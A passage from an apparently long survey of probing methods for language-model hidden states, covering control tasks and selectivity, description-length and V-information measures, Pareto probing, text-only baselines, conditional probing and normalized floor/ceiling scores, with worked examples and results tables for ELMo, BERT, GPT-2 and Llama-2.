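| | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% dropout | Linear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | MLP-1 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | MLP-2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Reduced to 10 dimensions | Linear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | MLP-1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| | MLP-2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

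The default probes score almost the same on the real tags, but MLP-1 scores over 20 points higher than the linear probe on the random tags. MLP-1 has ample capacity to memorize. ELMo's hidden states have 1,024 numbers, so MLP-1 has just over a million weights, and Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count about 950,000 words in the same training set. Using a linear probe does not rule out memorizing either, since the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right with only about 46,000 weights.

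Dropout was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time. It sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, which usually stops the network from relying on quirks of individual examples. Here it made both MLPs slightly less selective on part of speech, probably because a word keeps the same random tag every time it occurs, so the tag isn't a quirk of individual examples.

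Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, and lowered MLP-1's accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Penalizing large weights or training on fewer sentences could also help, although training on fewer sentences made the probes much less accurate on the syntactic task. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so researchers who want a selective MLP have to search for one.

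The number of weights is only a rough guide to a probe's capacity. With 10 hidden units, MLP-1 has about 11,000 weights, fewer than a quarter as many as the full linear probe, but it scores higher on the random tags (80.6% compared with 71.2%). Hewitt and Liang's text is inconsistent about whether this MLP had 10 or 45 units. With 45, it would have about as many weights as the linear probe, so the number of weights still wouldn't explain its higher score.

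The results on syntax were less clear. The simplest probe here was bilinear, scoring a pair of words by multiplying their hidden states together through a table of weights. Its accuracy was 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The figure of 16.7 in Hewitt and Liang's running text is for the version with dropout.) MLP-1 did slightly better on the control task, where the rules are arbitrary, than on the real one (93.0% against 92.3%), for a selectivity of −0.7.

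### Linear or nonlinear probes?

Before control tasks existed, researchers disagreed about which kind of probe to use. Supporters of linear probes wanted to find information that is easy to extract, and worried that a more complex probe might learn the task itself. Others replied that a model could encode a property in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss. Belinkov notes that in several studies complex probes scored higher but ranked models and layers in much the same order, which made the choice seem unimportant. Ranking them by selectivity can give a different order, however.

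For part of speech in ELMo, the case for a linear probe is strong, because MLP-1 is only 0.1 points more accurate and is more than 21 points less selective. For syntax, there is a trade-off. Even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned the probes for selectivity, MLP-2 was more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% vs. 91.0%) but less selective (3.0 vs. 7.9). They concluded that some information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear probe. That may be right, but with selectivity so low, the extra accuracy could also come from the MLP's greater capacity.

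Hewitt and Liang also examined the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLPs on part of speech. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns before another noun, as in "rental equipment", where the annotators had tagged "rental" as an adjective. But they often mislabeled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the MLPs were detecting a plural ending and a proper name separately, then combining them into a tag that the hidden state did not support. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, the MLPs were computing these labels instead of reading them from the hidden state.

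*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a related problem in causal abstraction, a field where researchers try to match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found that if the mapping between states and steps is complex enough, even a randomly initialized network can appear to implement the algorithm. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, and checking carefully whenever an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails.

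### Should researchers use the best-scoring probe?

Pimentel and colleagues argued instead that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the hidden states reveal about the labels, and a more accurate probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the hidden states encoding it.

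Choosing the most accurate probe is sensible for finding out how much information is available in principle, but it works less well for finding out what a model has learned. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the more accurate probe was worse at distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one. They compared ELMo's first layer with an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. With a linear probe, ELMo's lead on part of speech was 0.9 points (97.2% compared with 96.3%). With MLP-1, it was 0.2 points (97.3% compared with 97.1%).

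Pimentel and colleagues also objected that the random tags in control tasks look nothing like natural language, because they remove all ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one tag everywhere. The real task requires the probe to use context, while the control task rewards it for ignoring context, so a difference between the two scores partly reflects how ambiguous the words are, and not only whether the labels are meaningful.

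Another complaint was that selectivity penalizes memorizing, even though knowing a language requires memorizing what words mean. This seems to confuse memorizing by the language model with memorizing by the probe. A language model that has memorized which words are nouns has learned something about English, and a probe should be able to detect it. Control tasks are meant to detect a probe that memorizes the tags from its own training labels. The complaint is stronger against choosing a probe by selectivity alone, since a probe can be selective simply because it is bad at looking up words, and it might then miss information that the model stores word by word.

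### Do random labels isolate the probe's contribution?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, because the model could not have encoded randomly drawn tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with this reasoning while testing an alternative to probes on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer decoder-only model.

Their method gives the model a sentence followed by the word to be labelled and takes its next token as the label, so it needs no separate classifier. The researchers keep the model frozen and train a prefix that steers it towards the right kind of answer. For part of speech, the prefix is 200 artificial tokens placed before the input. They compared this prompting method against a linear probe and an MLP probe, on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The table shows accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags and on a control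 task.

| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Untrained copy, real tags | Untrained copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting did well on one safeguard and badly on the other. On the untrained copy, it barely beat the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. But it scored 74.48% on the control task with the trained model, so its selectivity was the lowest of the three, at 19.8.

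Control accuracy fell sharply for every method when Li and colleagues switched to the untrained copy. For the MLP, it fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. If the control task measured only the probe's capacity, changing the model should have made no difference. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

This conclusion seems correct, but it doesn't show that prompting learns little by itself. The prefix works by influencing the computation in GPT-2's layers, so prompting may fail on the untrained copy because a network with random weights has no useful computation to influence, not because the prefix has low capacity. Li and colleagues offered a similar explanation and acknowledged that a trained prefix could also learn the task. The comparison between the MLP and the linear probe needs care too, because the MLP received a weighted mix of all the layers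 and the linear probe received only the last one.

Voita and Titov's results on ELMo show how the hidden states affect control accuracy. They ran MLP-2 on ELMo's context-free word vectors (layer 0) and its two recurrent layers.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A word vector without context clearly identifies the word, which is all the control task requires, but the real task requires distinguishing the two uses of "saw", which the vector cannot do. In the higher layers, the hidden states also carry context, the word itself becomes harder to identify, and accuracy on the random tags falls.

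Control accuracy measures how easily a given probe, trained on a given amount of data, can identify words from a given set of hidden states and memorize a label for each. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus control accuracy.

The same point undermines a well-known defense of control tasks. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) replied to Pimentel and colleagues that the distinction between encoding and learning is real, because a probe's error depends both on the information in the hidden states and on how well the probe fits the task. That argument is sound, but they also argued that control tasks are equivalent to the alternative Pimentel and colleagues had proposed, which keeps the real labels and removes information from the hidden states, for example by replacing each one with a context-free vector for its word. Their proof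 of this equivalence assumes that the random tags are independent of the hidden states, and if they were, no probe could beat chance on a control task.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also offer little support for the equivalence. They trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked the settings by each criterion. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is read in the same way as Kendall's τ, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They described this agreement as high because the correlations were no better, between 0.06 and 0.18, when they compared rankings by the same criterion measured first by accuracy and then by the probe's training loss. It seems more natural to conclude that all of these rankings were only weakly correlated.

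### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Several studies had found that probes identify parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but selectivity was higher for the second layer. The table shows the linear probe's results, including those for the untrained network on ELMo's word vectors. Accuracy on the random tags is part-of-speech accuracy minus selectivity.

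| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead of layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points behind on selectivity. MLP-1 showed the same reversal on part of speech and on syntax. Hewitt and Liang described the pattern as consistent across all their probes, but the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7, compared with 6.2 on layer 2).

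They suggested that probes use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech, and that this clue is easier to extract from layer 1. The numbers fit that explanation, but they don't show that layer 2 represents part of speech better. Layer 2's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from the random tags, where its accuracy is 6 points lower than layer 1's, and it is also slightly less accurate on the real tags.

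Selectivity is more informative when two sets of hidden states give nearly the same accuracy. A probe predicts part of speech about as accurately from ELMo's layer 2 as from the untrained network, but words are much harder to identify from layer 2. The layer 2 probe therefore probably relies on something else to reach a similar score, most likely grammatical information that ELMo acquired in training.

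Barez and colleagues go further and take high selectivity as a sign that the representation itself encodes the property. The untrained network is a counterexample to the stronger readings of this claim. With the linear probe, its selectivity is 20.6, well above the 4.5 of the default MLP-1 on ELMo's trained first layer, even though the untrained network's recurrent layers had learned nothing. Its word vectors came from the trained ELMo and presumably carried information about parts of speech, so the probe may have found a real pattern. But it would be a mistake to take 20.6 as evidence that the recurrent layers encoded grammar.

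Selectivity also misses shortcuts that do not depend on the word itself. For example, a probe might memorize that the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective. A control task cannot measure how much a probe gains this way, because its random tags do not depend on neighboring words. Comparing against an untrained network can measure this gain, because the network's hidden states preserve the neighboring words. Barez and colleagues recommend using both checks and repeating the experiment with different random starting points and data splits.

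A researcher can probe an untrained network for any property, including the writer's age. Control tasks work less well for whole texts than for single words because they need items that appear in both the training and test data with the same random label, and whole texts hardly ever recur.

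## Can we measure how easily information is extracted, instead of accuracy alone?

Pimentel and colleagues recommended the most accurate probe available because they see probing as a way to estimate mutual information. The same view led them to an awkward conclusion, which is that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the language model. For a label *T* and a hidden state *R*, the mutual information is

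*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the entropy of the label, its average uncertainty in bits. *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's average loss on held-out text gives an upper limit for it. For English parts of speech, *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on multilingual BERT reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits.

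The trouble comes from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, so they cannot carry more information about a label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the sentence can be recovered from them, so they cannot carry less either. BERT's hidden states then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text, and so do those of an untrained network that meets the same condition.

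For decoder-only models, this condition is close to proven. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, both before and after training, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. The proof does not cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. The causal mask also changes the argument for single words, because an earlier token's hidden state identifies only the text up to that point. The state for "Bark" at the start of a sentence therefore carries less information about the word's part of speech than the whole sentence does.

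The amount of information is therefore the wrong thing to measure if we want to know what a model has learned, but this does not make probing pointless. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make syntactic information easier to extract, and called for a rigorous way to measure how easily information can be extracted.

Their own comparison of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, shows why a measure of ease of extraction was needed. In theory, fastText cannot carry more information about a word's tag than BERT does, since the word itself can be recovered from BERT's hidden state. But the estimates for part of speech favored BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe's remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The Turkish training set had about 38,000 words, and fastText's simpler vectors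 were presumably easier for the probe to learn from.

### Counting bits

Voita and Titov treat ease of extraction as a communication problem. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she needs to send him the labels.

If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, Alice can send that label in −log₂ *p* bits. That is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5, and 3.3 bits for 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the length of the message. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and a large enough probe could have memorized every label, so a fair count has to include the bits Bob needs to get the probe.

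The online code includes this cost without ever sending the probe. Alice sends a small first portion of the labels using a uniform code, which treats every label as equally likely. She and Bob then train identical probes on that portion, and she uses the probe's predictions to send the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are *n* labels of *K* kinds, and the portions end at *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₛ = *n*, the total is

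*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples and the sum runs over every portion after the first. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total at each step.

Consider 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of each kind. A uniform code needs 1,000 bits. The online code might go as follows.

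| Labels sent | Examples used to train the probe | Average bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 201–500 | 200 | 0.40 | 120 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 120 |

The online code takes 400 bits, so the compression is 1,000/400, or 2.5. If a coin flip had decided each label, earlier labels would not help predict later ones. The best possible probe would give each label a probability of 50%, for a compression of 1. A real probe would pick up accidental patterns and make some confident mistakes, pushing the compression below 1.

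Two probes can reach the same final accuracy but have different code lengths, because the one that learns from fewer examples uses fewer bits during training. Zhang and Bowman saw this effect when they cut the probe's training data and the gap between trained and untrained networks widened.

Compression can be high just because one label is common. If 950 of the 1,000 labels are "no", someone who knows only that proportion can send them all in about 286 bits. That is a compression of 3.5 without using the hidden states, so a compression figure needs a baseline as much as an accuracy figure does.

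Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

*L* = KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E Σⱼ log₂ *p*(*y*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ)

Here *α* is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and *β* is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far *β* is from *α*, which is the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels, averaged over weights drawn from *β*. A weight that can be imprecise without hurting the predictions takes few bits to send. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, but the variational code also shows how large a probe the task requires.

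### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov measured both code lengths on ELMo, using real part-of-speech tags and a control task's random tags. The table gives the online code length in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags | Compression, real tags | Compression, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 | 302 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 96 | 515 | 53.1 | 9.9 |
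| 2 | 115 | 717 | 44.3 | 7.1 |

At layer 0, the same probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is 75% longer. The probe needs many examples to memorize a random tag for each word. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, while the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

The random tags still compress far better than coin flips would, because the probe can reuse the tags it has memorized and because some tags are much more common than others.

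With the variational code, the researchers could see the difference in the size of the probe. They started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and training removed units that added more to the code length than they saved. At ELMo's layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang, by contrast, had to search for a suitably small probe by hand.

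Code lengths also depended less on the details of training. In eight of ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopted description length because ordinary probing results depend heavily on the choice of settings.

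But description length depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that this can reverse the ranking of two representations. Suppose each input is a string of 1,000 bits, and the label depends on whether the sum of a certain subset of the bits is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong 11% of the time, and the other is the original string.

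The code for the noisy copy takes about half a bit per label, however many labels there are. With the original string, a suitable probe can only guess until it has seen about 1,000 examples, but then it can learn the rule and make no more mistakes. For 1,000 labels, the codes take about 500 bits for the noisy copy and 1,000 for the string. For 4,000 labels, they take about 2,000 and 1,000, so the string now has the shorter code. The ranking by accuracy also reverses, but with fewer labels.

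Whitney and colleagues proposed first choosing a target loss that would count as solving the task, then either counting the examples a probe needs to reach it or adding up only the loss above that target. If the target is 0.1 bits per label, a probe trained on the noisy copy never reaches it, but one trained on the string does after about 1,000 examples. This seems a better measure when a researcher can name a sensible target and has enough data to reach it. However, many probing datasets are small, and it is hard to say what loss on subject number would count as success.

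### Accuracy against complexity

Another approach is to compare many probes instead of choosing one. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained probes ranging from very simple to complex on each representation, and plotted accuracy against complexity. They kept the Pareto optimal probes, those for which no other probe was both simpler and more accurate.

Suppose four probes have complexities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 85%, 92%, 90% and 93%. The third drops out because the second is simpler and more accurate. The other three form the Pareto frontier. The area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.93, or about 0.81. A representation scores well if even simple probes are accurate on it.

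The researchers measured complexity in several ways. For linear probes, one measure was the nuclear norm of the weight matrix *W*, the sum of its singular values, which tends to be small when *W* uses few independent directions. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels and recorded how accurately the probe could fit them on its training data. Unlike a control task, shuffling gives each token its own random label, so the probe cannot succeed by learning one label per word.

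In their part-of-speech results, the best representation with the simplest linear probes was, strangely, a one-hot vector, which identifies the word but not its context. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. The researchers attributed this to the task, because a probe can get most tags right from the word alone.

They therefore tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word each word depends on. Under the shuffled-label measure, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. It fell slightly behind fastText in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), where the training set had only about 3,000 words.

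The frontier shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but researchers still have to choose how to measure complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the variational code has a similar weakness, since a researcher can favor some probes over others by changing *α*.

### Information for a limited reader

An encrypted message contains full information about the original text, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, used this example to argue for a definition of information that depends on the reader. They specify a family *V* of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve when predicting *Y* from *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest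 it can achieve without seeing *X*. The difference is the V-information:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase V-information. Suppose *a* and *b* are two random bits, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The bits determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe on *a* and *b* can do no better than guess, so the V-information for linear probes is zero. If one layer of a network adds the product *ab* to the representation, the label becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which a linear probe can compute. The V-information rises to 1 bit, although the layer has added no new information.

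V-information answers the argument from the data-processing inequality, because a language model can make syntax available to a linear probe even though the sentence already determined it. It also makes sense of the Turkish result, since fastText can have more V-information than BERT for a particular kind of probe.

The definition changes little about how probing is done. To estimate V-information for linear probes, a researcher trains a linear probe and reports how many bits lower its loss is than that of a predictor that ignores the input. Xu and colleagues proved that such estimates become reliable with enough data if the family of probes is not too complex. But the researcher still has to choose the family, so the disagreement over linear and nonlinear probes remains. V-information also doesn't account for the number of examples needed to find the best predictor. If the family includes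 probes that can memorize a tag for every word, a control task will have high V-information.

*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) avoids the choice of classifier family by not training a classifier. The method starts with each labeled hidden state as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest two clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label. If it ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. For 17 part-of-speech tags, hidden states from BERT-base formed 17 clusters, while those from RoBERTa-large, a later encoder of the same type, formed 1,487.

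A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so that second number may not mean the geometry is completely different. The cluster count seems to be very sensitive to a few awkward points. The distances between clusters may be more useful. On a task of classifying how two nouns are related, 93% of the best classifier's errors involved the 20 closest of the 45 pairs of labels.

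### When does the choice of measure change the conclusion?

Selectivity and description length disagree most clearly on which of ELMo's two recurrent layers is better for part of speech. Layer 2 has higher selectivity, but layer 1 has a shorter description length on the real tags, at 96,000 bits against 115,000. Description length is more convincing here, because layer 2's higher selectivity comes from its worse performance on the random tags. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from that for the random tags would bring the problem back, since the difference is larger for layer 2, again because of the random tags.

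Selectivity would also mislead at layer 0. The shorter code for the real tags shows that ELMo's word vectors have a real connection with parts of speech, but selectivity is negative there, so a researcher might conclude that they have none.

The measures mostly agree when a trained network is compared with an untrained one. Voita and Titov ran edge probing on ELMo and on a copy with random weights above the word vectors. For part of speech at layer 1, the trained model gave 97.8% accuracy and an online code of 192,000 bits, while the random one gave 95.7% and 294,000 bits. They presented such results as a success for description length. However, the random model's error rate is almost twice the trained model's (4.3% against 2.2%), while its code is only about 1.5 times as long. The accuracy gap looks small mainly because both figures are close to 100%.

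Small differences in code length also need care, because the online and variational codes can disagree about them. On coreference, the online code was longer for the untrained network than for the word vectors alone (65,000 bits against 60,000), while the variational code was shorter (54,500 against 57,400). The two codes also ranked ELMo's trained layers differently on entities and relations. Voita and Titov wrote that the two methods agree, which is true of the large differences but not of these.

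For properties of whole texts, such as the writer's age, description length has a practical advantage over selectivity because it does not need a control task. But a short code shows only that the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states. If younger writers mention school more often, a probe could predict age from the word "school", and the code would be short even if the model had done little more than preserve that word.

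## How much of the score could be had from the text alone?

Single words such as "school", or a text's topic or length, can reveal the label, and a probe can then score well even if the language model has computed nothing beyond them. Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the text, or simple features of it, but not the hidden states.

### Why random labels miss the problem

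Suppose a dataset has 200 messages, 100 by teenagers and 100 by adults. The word "homework" occurs in 80 of the teenagers' messages and 10 of the adults'. The rule "teenager if the message contains 'homework', otherwise adult" correctly classifies 80 of the teenagers' messages and 90 of the adults', or 85% overall. If the language model only records which words have occurred, a linear probe can pick out "homework" from its hidden states and score about 85% too.

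To check this score with random labels, a researcher flips a coin to label each message and trains the probe again. The 90 messages containing "homework" are now split about evenly between the two labels, so the word no longer helps. Memorizing the training messages doesn't help either, because none of them appear in the test set. The probe scores about 50%, so its selectivity is 35 points. That is higher than the 26 points for Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech in ELMo, even though this model has computed nothing about age. Random labels remove the link between the word and the label, so this check can't show whether the original score depended on that link.

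In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe identified the emotion in a description with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A classifier given only the words of the descriptions scored 54.6%. The best probe therefore beat the shuffled-label probe by 53 percentage points, but the text-only classifier by only 9.

### Building a text-only baseline

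The most common baseline uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns each text into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary. In a simple version, each number is the word's count in the text multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number that contain the word. If 950 of 1,000 texts contain "the" and 20 contain "homework", each "the" counts for 0.05 and each "homework" for 3.9. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, then learns to predict the label from these numbers.

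The best text-only classifier is hard to guess, so several are worth trying. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for unsafe prompts with classifiers based on single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. Of these classifiers, the one using character sequences worked best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label, and reports the probe's lead over the stronger of the two.

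The baseline should also be trained on as many labeled examples as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A researcher who trained the baseline on the smaller set and the probe on the larger one would overstate what the hidden states add.

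The comparison can also be unfair if one input has more features than the other. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) therefore reduces both the hidden states and the TF-IDF lists to 64 numbers and uses the same classifier on each. If the hidden states still do better, the paper treats this only as better prediction, not as evidence of a cause.

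Word counts ignore most of a sentence's structure, so they make a weak baseline for some properties. On sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUC of 0.83 for TF-IDF and 0.97 for a probe-based method, and attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. That explanation is reasonable, but the hidden states could beat word counts just by preserving which words are adjacent.

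### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can also understate what a layer contributes. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) considers a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone does not determine it.

A probe can score far below the baseline even when its layer contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks. Suppose that 90 of 100 test words have their usual tag and 10 do not. The baseline is a probe on the embedding layer, which identifies each word without its context, so it gets the 90 right. The layer under study encodes the correct tag for the other 10 words and nothing about the 90. A probe on that layer gets the 10 right and has to guess the rest, perhaps getting 18 of them right by always choosing "noun". It scores 28%, 62 points below the baseline.

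Conditional probing joins the two sets of vectors end to end. If *B* is the baseline and *H* is the hidden state, the result is

score on [*B*; *H*] − score on [*B*; 0]

where the zeros fill the place of the missing hidden state. In the example, the combined probe gets all 100 words right, so the layer's contribution is 100 − 90, or 10 points. The layer no longer loses points for information that it lacks but the baseline has.

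Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and measured the results in bits of V-information. For ELMo, simple subtraction put the first recurrent layer ahead of the second on part of speech, by 0.20 bits to 0.16. Conditional probing, which gives the probe the word's identity separately, narrowed this to 0.22 against 0.20. It did not reverse the order of the layers, whereas selectivity does. Part of layer 1's lead therefore came from preserving the word's identity better, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

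In the 12-layer version of RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of what faded was already in the embedding layer, while the information from context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditional probing did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

The choice of baseline matters because a layer can improve on a single word's embedding just by copying in information from neighboring words, which even an untrained network does. Many probes on decoder-only models read only the last token of a text, and the embedding layer at that position identifies only that token. For these probes, the baseline has to use the whole text.

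### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Conditional probing measures what a layer adds, but not how much it could have added. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher from October 2026, so others have had little time to check its results.

For a numerical target such as latitude, the score is *R*², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Let *T* be the target, *I* the full input and *O* a restricted part of it that the researcher chooses in advance. Then

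floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

Var(*T* | *O*) is the variance that remains in the target once *O* is known. The floor is therefore the best possible score from the restricted input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from everything the model received. The difference between them is the headroom. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

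*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Garg's re-analysis of probes that predict where places are in the world, the spelling of the place names alone gives a floor of 0.61. The probe on Llama-2-70B scored 0.91, so with the ceiling set to 1, *U* = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77. A probe that scored 0.61 would have a *U* of zero, even though 0.61 might look like a good score by itself.

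The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task that requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on those differences. When Garg switched to noisier data, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. *U* was 0.78 before the switch and 0.82 after it, so the model still represented about the same share of the available information. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved, which on its own would have wrongly suggested that the model's representation had deteriorated.

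*U* becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling, because an error of *e* in the probe's score changes *U* by *e* divided by the headroom. With a ceiling of 1, an error of 0.01 changes *U* by 0.02 if the floor is 0.50 and by 0.5 if the floor is 0.98. Errors in the floor can matter as much. A probe that scores 0.97 has a *U* of 0.25 if the floor is 0.96, and −0.5 if it is 0.98. In Garg's re-analysis of probes for user demographics, the floors are between 0.92 and 0.98, so Garg compares the raw scores instead.

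The formal definitions also differ from how they are applied to language models. The letters of a place name practically identify the place, and the place determines its coordinates, so by the formal definition spelling would have a floor close to 1 and leave almost no headroom. Garg instead reports how well a fixed set of classifiers can learn the target from spelling, using the probe's own training examples. The headroom above that floor then includes facts the language model learned in training, such as where Lima is. This comparison is sensible, but it depends on the classifiers, and a better classifier would raise the floor and lower *U*. The reported *U* is therefore approximate, since weak classifiers can make it too high, while setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive *U*.

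### Geography, Othello and truth

Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's hidden states at the last token of each name. Garg fitted classifiers to sequences of two to four characters in the same names. The table shows *R*² and *U* for the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | *U*, 7B | *U*, 70B |
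|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
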